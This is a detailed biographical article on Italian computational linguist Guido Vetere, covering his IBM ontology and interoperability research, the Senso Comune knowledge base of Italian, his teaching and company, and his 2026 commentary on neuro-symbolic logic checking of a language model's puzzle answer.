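# Guido Vetere's career at IBM Italy, in university teaching and as a writer on AI

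## Studies with Tullio De Mauro and research at IBM in Rome

Guido Vetere is an Italian philosopher of language and computational linguist who spent most of his career at IBM Italia, where he led the Center for Advanced Studies, a research unit with sites in Rome and Trento. He later became an adjunct professor of artificial intelligence at Università Guglielmo Marconi and head of the AI company Isagog. Vetere has a humanities degree, while most people who run industrial research in computing come from engineering, mathematics or computer science. Much of his work at IBM stayed close to that background, dealing with what a word or a data field refers to and how to get two programs to use it in the same way.

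Vetere graduated in philosophy of language at Sapienza University of Rome under Tullio De Mauro, one of Italy's best-known linguists, with a dissertation on computational linguistics. The main source on his education is *Guido Vetere*, a short author biography from the research center of Translated, a translation company. Gensini (2020) describes De Mauro as taking up questions that research of the 1940s and 1950s had left open, including the social side of language and how to interpret the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure correctly. The idea that a language belongs to the people who use it reappears in Senso Comune, the knowledge base of Italian that Vetere later helped build.

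The biography says only that Vetere graduated, but the author note to *Pervasive Software Environments for Supporting Disaster Responses* (2008), which he co-wrote with Catarci, de Leoni and others, credits him with a PhD in philosophy of language from Sapienza. A loose translation might explain the difference, since anyone with an ordinary Italian degree has the title *dottore*, but neither text confirms this. Neither mentions a degree in computer science.

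The biography gives no dates, so the years in which he graduated, joined IBM and took over the center are undocumented. The 2008 note calls him "manager and research coordinator" of the center in Rome, so he held that post by then. IBM had opened the first of its Centers for Advanced Studies in Toronto in 1990, according to the slides for *Ricerca ed Industria nell’Ecosistema del Cognitive Computing*, a talk given at Sapienza (Vetere, 2016). The slides list the centers as university-based incubators, one of IBM's ways of encouraging innovation in a particular region.

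### Rules, statistics and ontologies

Programmers have two broad ways of getting a computer to handle language. In the symbolic approach, people write down facts and rules, and a program uses logic to draw conclusions from them. In the statistical approach, a program extracts regularities from a large body of text. For example, the Italian word *pesca* can mean either "peach" or "fishing" in writing. A symbolic system might have a dictionary entry with both senses and a rule that the object of *mangiare*, "to eat", must be edible, so it would conclude that anyone eating a *pesca* is eating a peach. A statistical system would assign "peach" a higher probability because it has processed many sentences in which *mangiare* occurs near the fruit. People can check a symbolic system's reasoning, but someone has to write all the rules. A statistical system needs far less hand-written knowledge and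 handles messy text better, but its reasons are hard to inspect. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, are statistical. Their developers train them on large amounts of text to predict and generate language.

Vetere's early work was in symbolic AI, and its central tool was the ontology. In computing, an ontology is an explicit, formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A hospital ontology might include the rules that every surgeon is a doctor and every operation has exactly one patient. An ontology often supplies the vocabulary for a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and definitions that a program can query or reason over.

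*OntoSeek* (Guarino, Masolo and Vetere, 1999) describes an early example, a search system for online yellow pages and product catalogs. It matched requests to entries through a large ontology based on WordNet, an English lexical database that groups words of equivalent meaning into sets. A search for "car" could therefore find a dealer who advertises "automobiles", which a plain keyword search would miss, because both words are in the same set. Guarino and colleagues argued that this could raise both recall (the share of relevant entries that a search finds) and precision (the share of its results that are relevant). They deliberately limited the expressiveness of the language used to describe the entries so that the machine could do more with the descriptions. Vetere made the same compromise in later projects.

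### Why services misread each other

By the early 2000s many companies were splitting their software into services, separate programs that exchange messages over a network. This design, called service-oriented architecture, made it much easier to move data between systems, but it did not guarantee that the receiving system would interpret the data correctly. Zeng and Chan (2006) give the example of the sequence "071210", which one system can send to another without error but which could be a number, a string of characters or a date. As a date, it could mean 7 December 2010, 12 July 2010 or 10 December 2007.

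Business documents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Semantic mismatches hampering data exchange between heterogeneous web services* (Missikoff and Taglino, 2005) considers a buyer's program that sends a request for a quote to a supplier's program, although nobody designed the two to work together. The supplier's program can use the request directly only if details such as its structure, labels and coding match those the program was designed to handle. Even if the labels match, they may not mean the same thing. The survey *Semantic Integration* (2004) lists, among the common mismatches between ontologies, one term for different concepts and different terms for one concept.

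Suppose a shop's sales and billing services both use the field "customer". In sales, a customer is anyone with an account, but in billing it is anyone who has paid an invoice.

| Person | Has an account | Has paid an invoice | "Customer" for sales | "Customer" for billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bruno | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carla | no, bought as a guest | yes | no | yes |

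Both services count two customers, so a program comparing the totals would find no error, even though only Bruno is on both lists. An ontology defines account holders and payers as separate classes and records which one each service calls "customers". A search for account holders who have paid then returns only Bruno. This ability of separate systems to exchange data and interpret it in the same way is called semantic interoperability.

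Vetere and Maurizio Lenzerini, a computer scientist at Sapienza who works on databases and logic, addressed this problem in *Models for semantic interoperability in service-oriented architectures* (*IBM Systems Journal*, 2005). The paper analyzes four basic models of interoperability and gives guidelines for choosing among them. It distinguishes the models by how service descriptions map to ontologies and by where the system evaluates the integration logic, the rules that reconcile one service's terms with another's.

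The shop illustrates both criteria. Sales and billing could tie their fields to one common ontology, or each could keep its own, with a rule connecting the two. The rules could run in a central program between the services or in the services themselves. The choice hardly matters with two services, but with twenty, a common ontology needs 20 mappings, while connecting every pair directly needs 190. However, someone has to get all twenty departments to agree on the common ontology and maintain that agreement.

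Vetere's other work from these years was on the decentralized option. In 2004 he, Lenzerini and three colleagues published Hyper, a framework for combining data across a peer-to-peer network, in which every computer can both supply and request data and none controls the others. In June 2005 he gave a tutorial on "Peer-to-Peer Semantic Integration" at a workshop in Porto, according to Missikoff and De Nicola's proceedings *Enterprise Modelling and Ontologies for Interoperability* (2005). IBM also funded Lenzerini's research. Sapienza University of Rome's *Research projects* lists a past project on data and service integration funded by an IBM Faculty Award. The listing does not mention Vetere, and any role he had in the award is undocumented.

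### WORKPAD

A project on software for disaster response applied these ideas in a harder setting. *WORKPAD* (Catarci, De Rosa and colleagues, 2006) describes a team with handheld computers that goes into an area after an earthquake to record damage to buildings. The maps, building records and earlier reports it needs are in the databases of several ministries and agencies, which never planned to combine them. The project began on 1 September 2006 with European Commission funding and was planned to last 36 months. It had eight partners, and the 2006 paper has authors from eight institutions: Sapienza and Tor Vergata in Rome, the Vienna University of Technology, Salzburg Research, the Spanish firm Moviquity, the Czech firm Software602, the civil protection department of Calabria, and IBM Italia.

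The design had two layers. At the front, the handhelds passed messages from device to device over their own wireless network, so they could work where the earthquake had destroyed the phone masts. Software on the team leader's device assigned tasks and revised the plan as people moved. If one member was about to walk out of range, the software could send a colleague after them to keep them connected. At the back, the control rooms shared data over a peer-to-peer network.

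Neither paper specifies which partner built which part. The back end is the most likely place for IBM's contribution, or at least Vetere's. The 2006 plan was to develop it along the lines of Hyper, and Vetere's listed research interests in 2008 included information integration and ontologies. The 2008 article has ten authors, two of whom worked for IBM, Vetere and the software engineer Berardino Salvatore.

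In the back end, each organization kept its own ontology, and administrators wrote mappings between them. A mapping pairs a query over one ontology with a query over another. For example, it might state that any building the fire service records as structurally damaged counts as a closed site for the police. The aim was to let an organization join quickly, without first adopting a large shared vocabulary. Catarci and colleagues acknowledge in their 2008 article that organizations need fewer mappings when they agree on more shared concepts.

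Organizations that share data may disagree about the facts. For example, the fire service's system might record building *e* as damaged while the city's system records it as undamaged. If the network merges the two sets of data, the result contains a contradiction, and the building's state is uncertain for everyone until someone corrects the data. Catarci and colleagues proposed a "doxastic" approach, from the Greek word for opinion, in which each system treats its own data as fact and data from other systems as opinion, labeled with its source. A query to the fire service's system would then return "damaged" as a fact, along with the city's contrary opinion. The two statements would not contradict each other, because one is recorded as fact and the other as opinion.

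This seems sensible for an emergency, since reports conflict all the time and nobody can stop to reconcile databases. But whoever asked the question still has to make the hard decision about whether to send people into the building. In 2008 the group was also still working out a complete version of the theory. The article describes an architecture and the screens of the handheld application, but includes no measurements from a real disaster.

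Speed was the other constraint. Description logics are a family of formal languages for defining classes of things, and most are restricted so that a program can always work out what follows from the definitions. Reasoning in the richer ones, including those behind the web's ontology standard OWL, can take time that grows exponentially in the worst case. WORKPAD's designers chose DL-Lite, a small member of the family that Lenzerini's group had published in 2005. Suppose the ontology classes every hospital as a public building, and a control room asks for all damaged public buildings. The software rewrites the question as "damaged public buildings or damaged hospitals" and passes it to an ordinary database. The reasoning is finished before the database reads any records, so adding data slows the system no more than it would slow a conventional database. The tradeoff is that the ontology can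 express only fairly simple things, roughly what fits in a standard software class diagram.

### Language technology and "cognitive computing"

By 2014 Vetere's address was the IBM center in Trento, and his work had moved from business data to text. This work followed Watson, the IBM question-answering system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by combining many separate components, including search engines, dictionaries, encyclopedias and ontologies. *Towards Model Driven Architectures for Human Language Technologies* (Di Bari, Tymoshenko and Vetere, 2014) addresses the difficulty of connecting the components of such systems, which takes a great deal of custom code because each has its own data format and labels.

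To solve this, they wrote one formal description of the system and generated much of the technical detail from it. The "model" in the title means this kind of description, not a language model. The description had four parts. The first covered the text itself, word by word and sentence by sentence. The second covered grammar, and the third covered the entities and concepts that a text mentions, with a uniform way of reaching outside knowledge bases. The fourth translated between different sets of grammatical labels. For Italian, the grammar part defined 55 word classes and 27 kinds of syntactic dependency, and 115 entries connected it to the labels of EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign for language software.

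The parser, which worked out the grammatical structure of a sentence, was statistical, while explicit descriptions connected its output to grammar and to knowledge about the world. To add a language, an engineer converted a collection of annotated sentences into the parser's format, trained the parser on them, adjusted the grammar description and filled in the table of labels. The code that processed the parser's output stayed the same. Di Bari and colleagues report that the method saved "significant development time", a claim based on their own experience of reusing the same descriptions for several conversions.

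Vetere presented the same combination at Sapienza University on 28 April 2016, in the talk whose slides also cover the history of the centers. His subject was "cognitive computing", IBM's name at the time for systems like Watson. He traced the idea to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 predicted a "very close coupling" between people and computers. One slide connects truth, knowledge and data in two ways, through the philosophers' justified belief in true propositions and through the synthesis of new knowledge from observed data. Another brings learning and reasoning together, with collections of text, dictionaries and ontologies as the resources. The slides show separate components for classifying a sentence, identifying its entities and finding the relations between them, all of which a single large language model now does.

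Much of the talk was about company business. Vetere presented six "imperatives" for IBM's relations with universities. The first was research, and the others included recruiting and revenue, in the form of sales opportunities arising from joint projects.

The slides show that he was still presenting for IBM in spring 2016. The date he left is undocumented. Italchamber's biography *Pietro Leo* names Leo, IBM Italy's chief scientist for research and business, as director of the Center of Advanced Studies, but it is undated and does not mention Vetere.

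## The Senso Comune knowledge base of Italian

On 27 November 2006, the IBM Italia Foundation held a symposium in Rome on semantics in information technology. The symposium led to Senso Comune, an open knowledge base of Italian that drew on both Vetere's training in linguistics and his work on ontologies. The name means "common sense", but the founders intended it as "common semantic knowledge", which is what speakers of a language know about its words.

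In *Senso Comune, an Open Knowledge Base for Italian*, Vetere, Oltramari and colleagues (2011) thought Italian needed such a resource because they saw the lack of open lexical data as one of the main obstacles to intelligent software for business and public services. In their account, English-speaking countries had WordNet, which was free and helped their software industry grow. Researchers could use several Italian counterparts, such as MultiWordNet, without charge, but these did not seem to play the same part in Italian industry. The article gives no figures on what companies were using.

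De Mauro, Vetere's former teacher, led the group and chaired the nonprofit association that ran the project. He also let it use the entries for 2,071 of the most frequent Italian words from his dictionary, the *Grande Dizionario Italiano dell'Uso*. These words cover about 90% of spoken and written Italian. IBM's Center for Advanced Studies hosted the team that designed the data model and wrote the software. Isabella Chiari of Sapienza and Elisabetta Jezek of the University of Pavia contributed linguistics, and Fabio Massimo Zanzotto of Tor Vergata contributed automatic parsing. Much of the work on the ontology came from people with ties to Italy's National Research Council: Alessandro Oltramari, Aldo Gangemi, Laure Vieu (who also worked in Toulouse), and Nicola Guarino (who had worked with Vetere on OntoSeek). The group also included Maurizio Lenzerini, Vetere's co-author on interoperability,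 and the computational linguist Malvina Nissim.

Turning a printed dictionary into data was harder than the team expected. Software often couldn't tell whether a phrase was a further sense of a word or an example of its use, a distinction human readers can usually make. Small inconsistencies in the printed text, which readers pass over, also made the conversion software's results unpredictable. The web platform opened in 2009, after a year of work. Like Wiktionary, it let volunteers edit entries and kept a history of their changes. Unlike Wiktionary, where a sense is text on a page, Senso Comune stored each sense as a separate item, so contributors could attach a synonym or a category to that sense alone. Contributors also needed the approval of the association's scientific committee. By 2011 the community had about 200 members, of whom about 40 were active.

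By then the knowledge base held some 130,000 words with 240,000 senses, from several sources. The public could download only De Mauro's 2,071 words while the association looked into copyright on the rest, and the license for those 2,071 barred commercial use. This is hard to reconcile with the original aim, since an Italian company could study the data but needed separate permission to build a product on them.

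### Why a sense is not a class

The simplest way to connect a dictionary to an ontology is to treat each sense as a class, so that the sense of "dog" is the class of dogs. OntoSeek came close to this with its ontology based on WordNet. The problem with treating senses as classes is that if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, but "is a kind of" often doesn't follow this rule in ordinary speech. A car seat is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture, yet few people would call a car seat furniture.

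In *Senso Comune*, an early account from 2010, Oltramari, Vetere and colleagues give this as their reason for recording synonyms and narrower terms only in the dictionary, with no counterpart in the ontology. Each sense still had its own concept in the ontology, under a broader category. The concept for *scarpa* ("shoe"), for example, was under ARTIFACT.

By 2011 the group had loosened the link, treating a meaning as a thing in its own right that exists because a society of speakers maintains it. A meaning "characterizes" the things that people use it to talk about, but it is not the class of those things. Jezek, Vieu and colleagues (2014), in *Enriching 'Senso Comune' with Semantic Role Sets*, describe senses as "tangential to reality", an idea they take from semiotics, the study of signs. People connect a word to a thing when they use the word.

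The group wrote its model in description logic, which WORKPAD had also used. Vetere and colleagues illustrate it with the noun "book", in the sense of a set of printed sheets, which they call BOOK-1:

BOOK-1 ⊑ MEANING ⊓ ∀characterize.ARTIFACT

The words in capitals are classes. The symbol ⊑ means "is included in", ⊓ means "and", and ∀ means "all" or "only". In this line, BOOK-1 is a meaning, and everything it characterizes is an artifact.

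However, people also use "book" for the text, as in "this book on logic is hard going". A text is a social object, which in this ontology is abstract, while an artifact is concrete. In "Mary burnt the book on logic", the word refers to both at once, since what burned was paper and what was on logic was the text. Adding ∀characterize.SOCIAL OBJECT to the definition would not help. Everything that BOOK-1 characterizes would then have to be an artifact and a social object at the same time, and if nothing can be both, BOOK-1 could not characterize anything. The group's solution was a combined type:

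BOOK-1 ⊑ MEANING ⊓ ∀characterize.(ARTIFACT•SOCIAL OBJECT)

ARTIFACT•SOCIAL OBJECT ≡ COMPLEX-TYPE ⊓ =1 member.ARTIFACT ⊓ =1 member.SOCIAL OBJECT

The dot joins the two names into the name of a new type, ≡ means "is the same class as", and =1 means "exactly one". A book is now a pair of one physical object and one text, so Mary can burn the object while the text is on logic. This definition is rather rigid, because a novel in three volumes has one text and three physical objects and so does not fit. A synonym of "book" would also need the same combined type for the two entries to stay logically consistent.

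Caselli, Chiari and colleagues, in *Senso Comune as a Knowledge Base of Italian language*, a 2014 paper that Vetere co-wrote, adopt a weaker relation called ontological commitment:

(S ↦ C) ⇔ ∃s, c | S(s) ∧ C(c) ∧ refers_to(s, c)

Here S is a sense, C is a category and ↦ means "commits to". ⇔ means "if and only if", ∃ means "there exist", the bar means "such that" and ∧ means "and". S(s) means that *s* is an occurrence of the sense, and C(c) means that *c* belongs to the category. A sense commits to a category if and only if at least one of its occurrences refers to at least one thing in the category. "Book" can commit to ARTIFACT because people speak of burning a book, and to SOCIAL OBJECT because they speak of finding a book difficult. The two commitments do not conflict, so no combined type is needed, and synonyms can have different categories.

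A program can infer less from the 2014 rule than from the original 2011 definition. For example, it may find "book" in a sentence, in the sense BOOK-1, and have to work out what kind of thing the word refers to. With the 2011 definition, it can conclude that the thing is an artifact, and therefore a concrete object with a location. If another record lists the same thing as a social object, it can report an error. With the 2014 rule it can do neither, because the rule guarantees only that some use of the word, somewhere, refers to an artifact. Caselli and colleagues concede that this "might be a limitation in many cases", and they allow a strict equivalence between sense and class where it is useful, such as for technical terms with a single meaning. WORKPAD had made a similar trade-off by storing other agencies' reports as opinions.

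The formula is also stronger than the sentence that introduces it in the paper. According to the sentence, if a sense commits to a category, then there are things in that category to which its occurrences *may* refer. The formula concerns actual reference and also holds in the other direction, so a single reference is enough to commit a sense to a category. Jezek and colleagues include vague and metaphorical references, so one metaphor in a poem could commit a sense to almost any category. The sentence is probably closer to how the project worked in practice, since people assigned the categories by judgment.

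### Sorting the nouns

The first large attempt to assign categories covered 4,586 senses of 1,111 very common nouns and took six months. Twelve students from Chiari's computational linguistics class at Sapienza placed each sense in one of 26 categories. Chiari, Vetere, Oltramari and four students then reviewed the choices and marked each as accepted, controversial or not accepted, before a final check for consistency. The categories came from a simplified version of DOLCE, a general ontology that Gangemi, Guarino, Oltramari and others had designed to reflect common sense and everyday language.

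Students did not need to know the ontology, because Oltramari had devised a series of yes-or-no questions that led to a category. Oltramari and colleagues give the questions for "shoe": "Can you touch or see a shoe?", "Can you count shoes?", "Can you say that a shoe is happening?" and "Is a shoe a product of human activity?" Answering yes, yes, no and yes classifies the shoe as an artifact.

Vetere and colleagues report that 2,685 senses (59%) had a settled classification. Another 1,537 (33%) caused discussion, and 364 (8%) revealed gaps or other problems in the ontology. These figures measure agreement and confidence, not accuracy, because there was no answer key for checking the students' answers.

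Students had little trouble classifying animals, people, artifacts, natural objects, substances and actions. The unstable categories were either very general, such as ENTITY, OBJECT and TANGIBLE, or abstract, such as IDEA, STATE and FUNCTION. IDEA was the most used category, with 689 senses, compared with 21 for ANIMAL. Students may have used it as a default for anything intangible.

The group responded by allowing more than one category per sense and adding categories. Because students had confused IDEA with SOCIAL OBJECT, the 2011 ontology covered both with a broader class, ABSTRACT ENTITY. By 2014 the group had replaced IDEA with a category for social or mental objects, with subcategories for information and organizations. It had also grouped qualities with functions and added a "collective" tag, so an annotator could label *gregge*, "herd", as a collective of animals.

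In a smaller experiment, Jezek and colleagues had annotators apply the revised categories to nouns in 66 example sentences for 22 verbs. They compared the choices of seven annotators, after excluding two who had misunderstood the task. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.41, or 0.46 with credit for partial agreement. It rose to 0.60 when the researchers merged the 30 categories in use into nine, so the annotators agreed better on broad categories than on finer distinctions.

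One of the sentences was *un ufficio che funziona*, "an office that works well". Two annotators classified the office as a place, two as an organization and two as a group of people. All seven could choose more than one category, but only the seventh did, choosing both place and people. None of these answers seems wrong, since an office, much like a book, can be more than one kind of thing.

### Matching the senses to MultiWordNet

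The group also tried to connect Senso Comune to other dictionaries, starting with MultiWordNet, whose Italian section follows the structure of the English WordNet. Senso Comune listed the senses of a word with no hierarchy, which MultiWordNet could supply. De Mauro's dictionary could in turn supply more Italian definitions for MultiWordNet, which had them for only 3,177 of its 38,653 Italian synonym sets (8%).

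In the manual part of this work, people looked for a MultiWordNet equivalent for each sense of De Mauro's basic nouns. By 2014 they had processed 6,730 senses and found at least one match for 2,131 of them, or 31.7%. About 76% of the matched senses corresponded to a single synonym set, and about 77% of the matched sets corresponded to a single sense. Neither resource was consistently more detailed than the other, so a difference in detail does not explain why two thirds of the senses had no match.

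Caselli and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the languages. They argue that MultiWordNet takes its list of meanings from English, while Italian divides up the world differently. They connect this with Saussure's principle that linguistic signs are arbitrary, a natural reading for a project led by De Mauro. They are probably partly right, but the experiment can't separate differences between languages from differences between dictionaries. Two Italian dictionaries would also disagree about where one sense ends and the next begins, and the group did not report comparing any. The size of the gap also depends on what is counted. In a separate sample of 46 nouns, limited to their most common senses, MultiWordNet covered 62%.

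Caselli, Vieu and colleagues (2014), in *Enriching the "Senso Comune" Platform with Automatically Acquired Data*, tested whether software could match word senses in Senso Comune with those in MultiWordNet. This is difficult because two definitions can describe the same meaning in different words. For "day" in the sense of a working day, Senso Comune has, in translation, "amount of hours of work done in one day", and MultiWordNet has "the recurring hours established by contract or usage for work". One method counted the words that two definitions shared. The other translated the Italian definitions into English with Google Translate, then compared them using a network of related concepts.

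The researchers scored the methods against pairs that people had matched by hand, 350 for verbs and 166 for nouns. They used precision and recall, as one would for a search system like OntoSeek, but with proposed pairs in place of search results. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays low if either number is low, so a program cannot earn a high score by proposing every possible pair. For nouns, the network method with no cutoff found 94% of the correct pairs, but only 12% of its proposals were right, for an F1 of 0.21. The best results came from merging the filtered output of both methods:

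| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of random matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Nouns | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

This is far better than chance, but a third of the proposed noun pairs were wrong and the software missed more than 60% of the correct verb pairs, so people would have had to check everything. The network method did better with machine-translated definitions and the English WordNet than with the Italian data directly. The researchers attribute this to limited coverage in the Italian section of MultiWordNet, and also mention differences in how the two dictionaries describe senses. Both explanations concern the dictionaries rather than the languages, which weakens the argument that the low match rate reflects different worldviews in Italian and English.

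The core of Senso Comune had 11,939 senses by this time, according to the same paper. Oltramari and colleagues had counted about 16,000 in 2010, for almost the same number of words. Neither paper explains the difference.

### After 2014

Work with the resource continued for a while, mostly as linguistic research by members of the group. *Automatic Domain Assignment for Word Sense Alignment* (Caselli and Strapparava, October 2014) described software meant to improve the matching of senses by assigning subject areas to Senso Comune's nouns, which it did with an F1 of 0.58.

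The group had also planned to annotate about 8,000 example sentences for verbs, recording who or what takes part in each event and in what role. A pilot covered about 6% of the sentences, and Ježek and Varvara report no annotation beyond it in their 2015 paper, *Instrument subjects without Instrument role*. They used the pilot data to argue that annotators confuse what a thing is with what it does in a sentence. In "the pen writes black", for example, three of eight annotators labeled the pen as an instrument because pens are instruments, although the sentence only describes the pen and mentions nobody using it.

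Vieu, Jezek and Van de Cruys (2015), in *Quantitative methods for identifying systematic polysemy classes*, took a different approach to the problem of "book". They searched a large collection of Italian web pages for phrases such as "burn the controversial book", in which the verb applies to the object and the adjective to the text. If a noun occurs with many different pairs like this, they reasoned, its two aspects are part of its meaning rather than an effect of one particular context. To check their results they needed an Italian resource that already recorded such regular double meanings, and the only one they knew of was a lexicon called Parole-Simple-CLIPS. Vieu and Jezek had both worked on Senso Comune for years and would have known of its multiple classifications, so there were probably too few of these to use.

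Other researchers still knew of the project in 2016. A paper in the *Proceedings of the Third Italian Conference on Computational Linguistics CLiC-it 2016* names it as a resource to which a new knowledge base could connect, and describes it as ontological descriptions of about 2,000 fundamental Italian terms. That is roughly the set of words De Mauro had provided at the start. It is undocumented whether the group finished the MultiWordNet matching or the verb annotation, or how long the association kept the platform running.

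## University teaching, Isagog and the use of logic with language models

Vetere was still presenting for IBM in April 2016. A few short notices connect him after that with two universities in Rome and a company, Isagog, but none gives a starting date. In September 2026 he published a conversation with a language model about a logic puzzle, and concluded that such models need to use formal logic to guarantee that their answers are correct. He had worked with formal logic since WORKPAD and Senso Comune, when people had to write every formula by hand.

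### Teaching posts

According to Translated's biography of him, Vetere is an adjunct professor of artificial intelligence in the Faculty of Applied Sciences and Technologies at Università Guglielmo Marconi, which does much of its teaching online. The courses he taught and the years he taught them are undocumented.

Università Guglielmo Marconi hires contract teachers for one academic year at a time, so an undated biography can't show whether Vetere still teaches there. In August 2026 its engineering department advertised contracts to teach six courses in 2026–27, at €2,000 each, in the *Avviso pubblico di manifestazione d'interesse per la copertura di contratti d'insegnamento* (2026). Two of the courses, semantic technologies and natural language processing, are close to Vetere's field. The semantic technologies course covers first-order logic, the simpler description logics and the translation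 of ordinary sentences into formulas. The notice doesn't list who taught these courses before, so it isn't evidence that Vetere taught either of them or gave one up.

He did have some contact with the university in late 2025. The program *Intelligenze non umane* (Università Guglielmo Marconi, 2025) lists a compulsory session for doctoral students in the humanities on 11 November, in which Vetere and the philosopher Mario De Caro were to discuss their new books. It gives affiliations for the other participants but not for Vetere or De Caro, so it doesn't show whether Vetere was on the staff.

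The evidence for a post at Sapienza is weaker. *I Quaderni di AgendaDigitale* (2024), the journal of the Italian technology site Agenda Digitale, lists him as "Guido Vetere, Università Sapienza di Roma" without a title or department. He studied at Sapienza and often worked with its researchers, but any teaching post there is undocumented. On his blog's "about" page, *Chi sono*, Vetere mentions neither university and writes only that he works on language and technology.

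### Isagog

De Biase (2026) writes in *Guido Vetere e la libertà di scelta nel mondo dell'AI* that Vetere founded Isagog and now runs it. De Biase calls the company an AI "boutique", which suggests a small, specialized firm. Translated's biography calls Isagog a startup and lists it as an Srl, an Italian limited company.

Neither description is as independent as a company filing or a customer's report would be. Translated published its biography of Vetere to introduce him as an author, and De Biase, who blogs on the same newspaper platform as Vetere, was recommending his book. Both descriptions say that Vetere heads the company, and there is no reason to doubt it. The founding date, products, customers and number of employees are undocumented. Neither source confirms that Isagog builds software combining language models with ontologies, though Vetere's background makes this plausible.

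### A puzzle for Claude

On 28 September 2026 Vetere (2026), in *Confessioni neurosimboliche di un modello linguistico* ("Neuro-symbolic confessions of a language model"), published a conversation with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. He began with a puzzle about a journal that has these rules:

- An issue can come out on Friday only if the scientific review is complete and either all the authors have approved or the editor has granted a waiver.
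- The authors can approve only if someone has told them about the corrections.
- The editor can grant a waiver only if an independent reviewer has given a favorable opinion.

Nobody has told the authors about the corrections, yet the issue comes out on Friday and complies with the rules. Vetere asked which condition had been met.

Claude correctly answered that the editor had granted a waiver, that the independent reviewer must have been favorable and that the review must be complete. When Vetere asked how it had reached this conclusion, Claude explained that the authors could not have approved, because approval requires something that did not happen. The rules demand an approval or a waiver, so there was a waiver. The waiver and the publication each have a further requirement, which must also have been met. Vetere then asked what tools it had used, and Claude replied that it had not used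 any, including web search, code execution or a logic solver.

Vetere concludes that a model can give formal guarantees of correctness only if it can come "out of the obscurity" of the neural network, whose reasoning is hard to inspect, and produce output in symbolic form.

Anyone can check this puzzle by hand, but a bank or a hospital might have hundreds of rules, and then the model's own list of steps would be less reassuring. Claude wrote the list after giving its answer, by the same process of generating text, so the list may not match the computation that produced the answer. One correct answer doesn't show how often Claude makes mistakes, but Vetere's argument doesn't depend on the rate. Even a model that is usually right can give a wrong answer with an equally fluent explanation, so the explanation alone can't guarantee that the answer is correct.

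### Translating the puzzle into logic

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, such as language models, with explicit logic or rules. In one common design, the language model translates a question into formulas, and a separate program works out what follows from them. For Vetere's puzzle, let P mean that the issue came out on Friday within the rules, R that the review is complete, A that all the authors approved, W that the editor granted a waiver, C that someone told the authors about the corrections, and F that the independent reviewer was favorable. The arrow → means "requires" or "only if", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

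| Rule or fact | Formula |
|---|---|
| Publication requires a complete review | P → R |
| Publication requires the authors' approval or a waiver | P → (A ∨ W) |
| Approval requires that someone told the authors about the corrections | A → C |
| A waiver requires a favorable opinion | W → F |
| Nobody told the authors about the corrections | ¬C |
| The issue came out on Friday within the rules | P |

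To check whether the editor granted a waiver, the program can assume the opposite, ¬W, and look for a contradiction. This method, called refutation, is also on the syllabus of Marconi's semantic technologies course. The program gets A ∨ W from P and the second formula. Given ¬W, A must be true. A and the third formula give C, which contradicts ¬C, so W is true. F then follows from W, and R from P. The program can print every step, and a different program can check them.

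If the six formulas are right, the answer is too. But the program has no access to the original sentences, so it can't detect a mistake in the translation. "Only if" is easy to get backwards. The model might write F → W instead of W → F, so that a favorable opinion guarantees a waiver. This does little harm in Vetere's puzzle, because the program still derives the waiver and only fails to derive the favorable opinion. But suppose someone did tell the authors about the corrections and the reviewer was favorable. The real rules then leave open whether there was a waiver, because the authors may have approved instead. With the reversed formula, the program derives a waiver through a valid proof.

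Vetere's own wording contains a less obvious trap. His text requires "at least one of the following conditions" and then gives three bullet points, but only the first of these contains conditions, namely the approval and the waiver. The other two state what an approval and a waiver require. A translation that followed the layout literally would treat all three as alternatives:

P → (R ∧ ((A ∨ W) ∨ (A → C) ∨ (W → F)))

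Here ∧ means "and". The part after R is true whatever happened. If the authors approved, A ∨ W is true. If they did not, A → C is true, because it only requires something when there is an approval. The requirement would therefore exclude nothing, and the program could no longer derive the waiver. Claude interpreted the bullet points as Vetere evidently meant them, and mentioned no ambiguity in its answer or its list of steps. Language models are good at working out what badly formatted text means, which logic programs can't do at all, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover that step.

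People can reduce this risk by testing the formulas on cases where they already know the answer. For example, an issue published with neither an approval nor a waiver should break the rules, but the literal translation allows it, so this test would reveal the mistake. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a translation is faithful.

Similar errors occur when language models turn text into entries for a knowledge base. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes language models that extract facts as triples, such as "editor – grants – waiver", as highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and prone to "ontological hallucinations". The paper uses a smaller specialized model instead, so its authors had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the usual method. Sensitivity to wording still matters here, because two prompts that mean the same thing could produce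 different formulas and therefore different proofs.

### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Less than two months after Vetere's post, the same idea had a much larger test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *L'AI ha dimostrato l'Ipotesi di Riemann?* (Maddmaths!, 2026) quotes his four-page note, in which he wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

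The code was too long for anyone to read, but nobody had to read it. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that they applied four criteria the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The formal statement must be the right one, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid.

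Two of these criteria guard against the kind of mistake that could spoil the journal puzzle. The hypothesis already had a formal definition, vetted by experts, in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. As Cornelißen points out, Alpöge therefore couldn't word the statement to suit the proof. The communities also put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem in Alpöge's code, and the two matched exactly.

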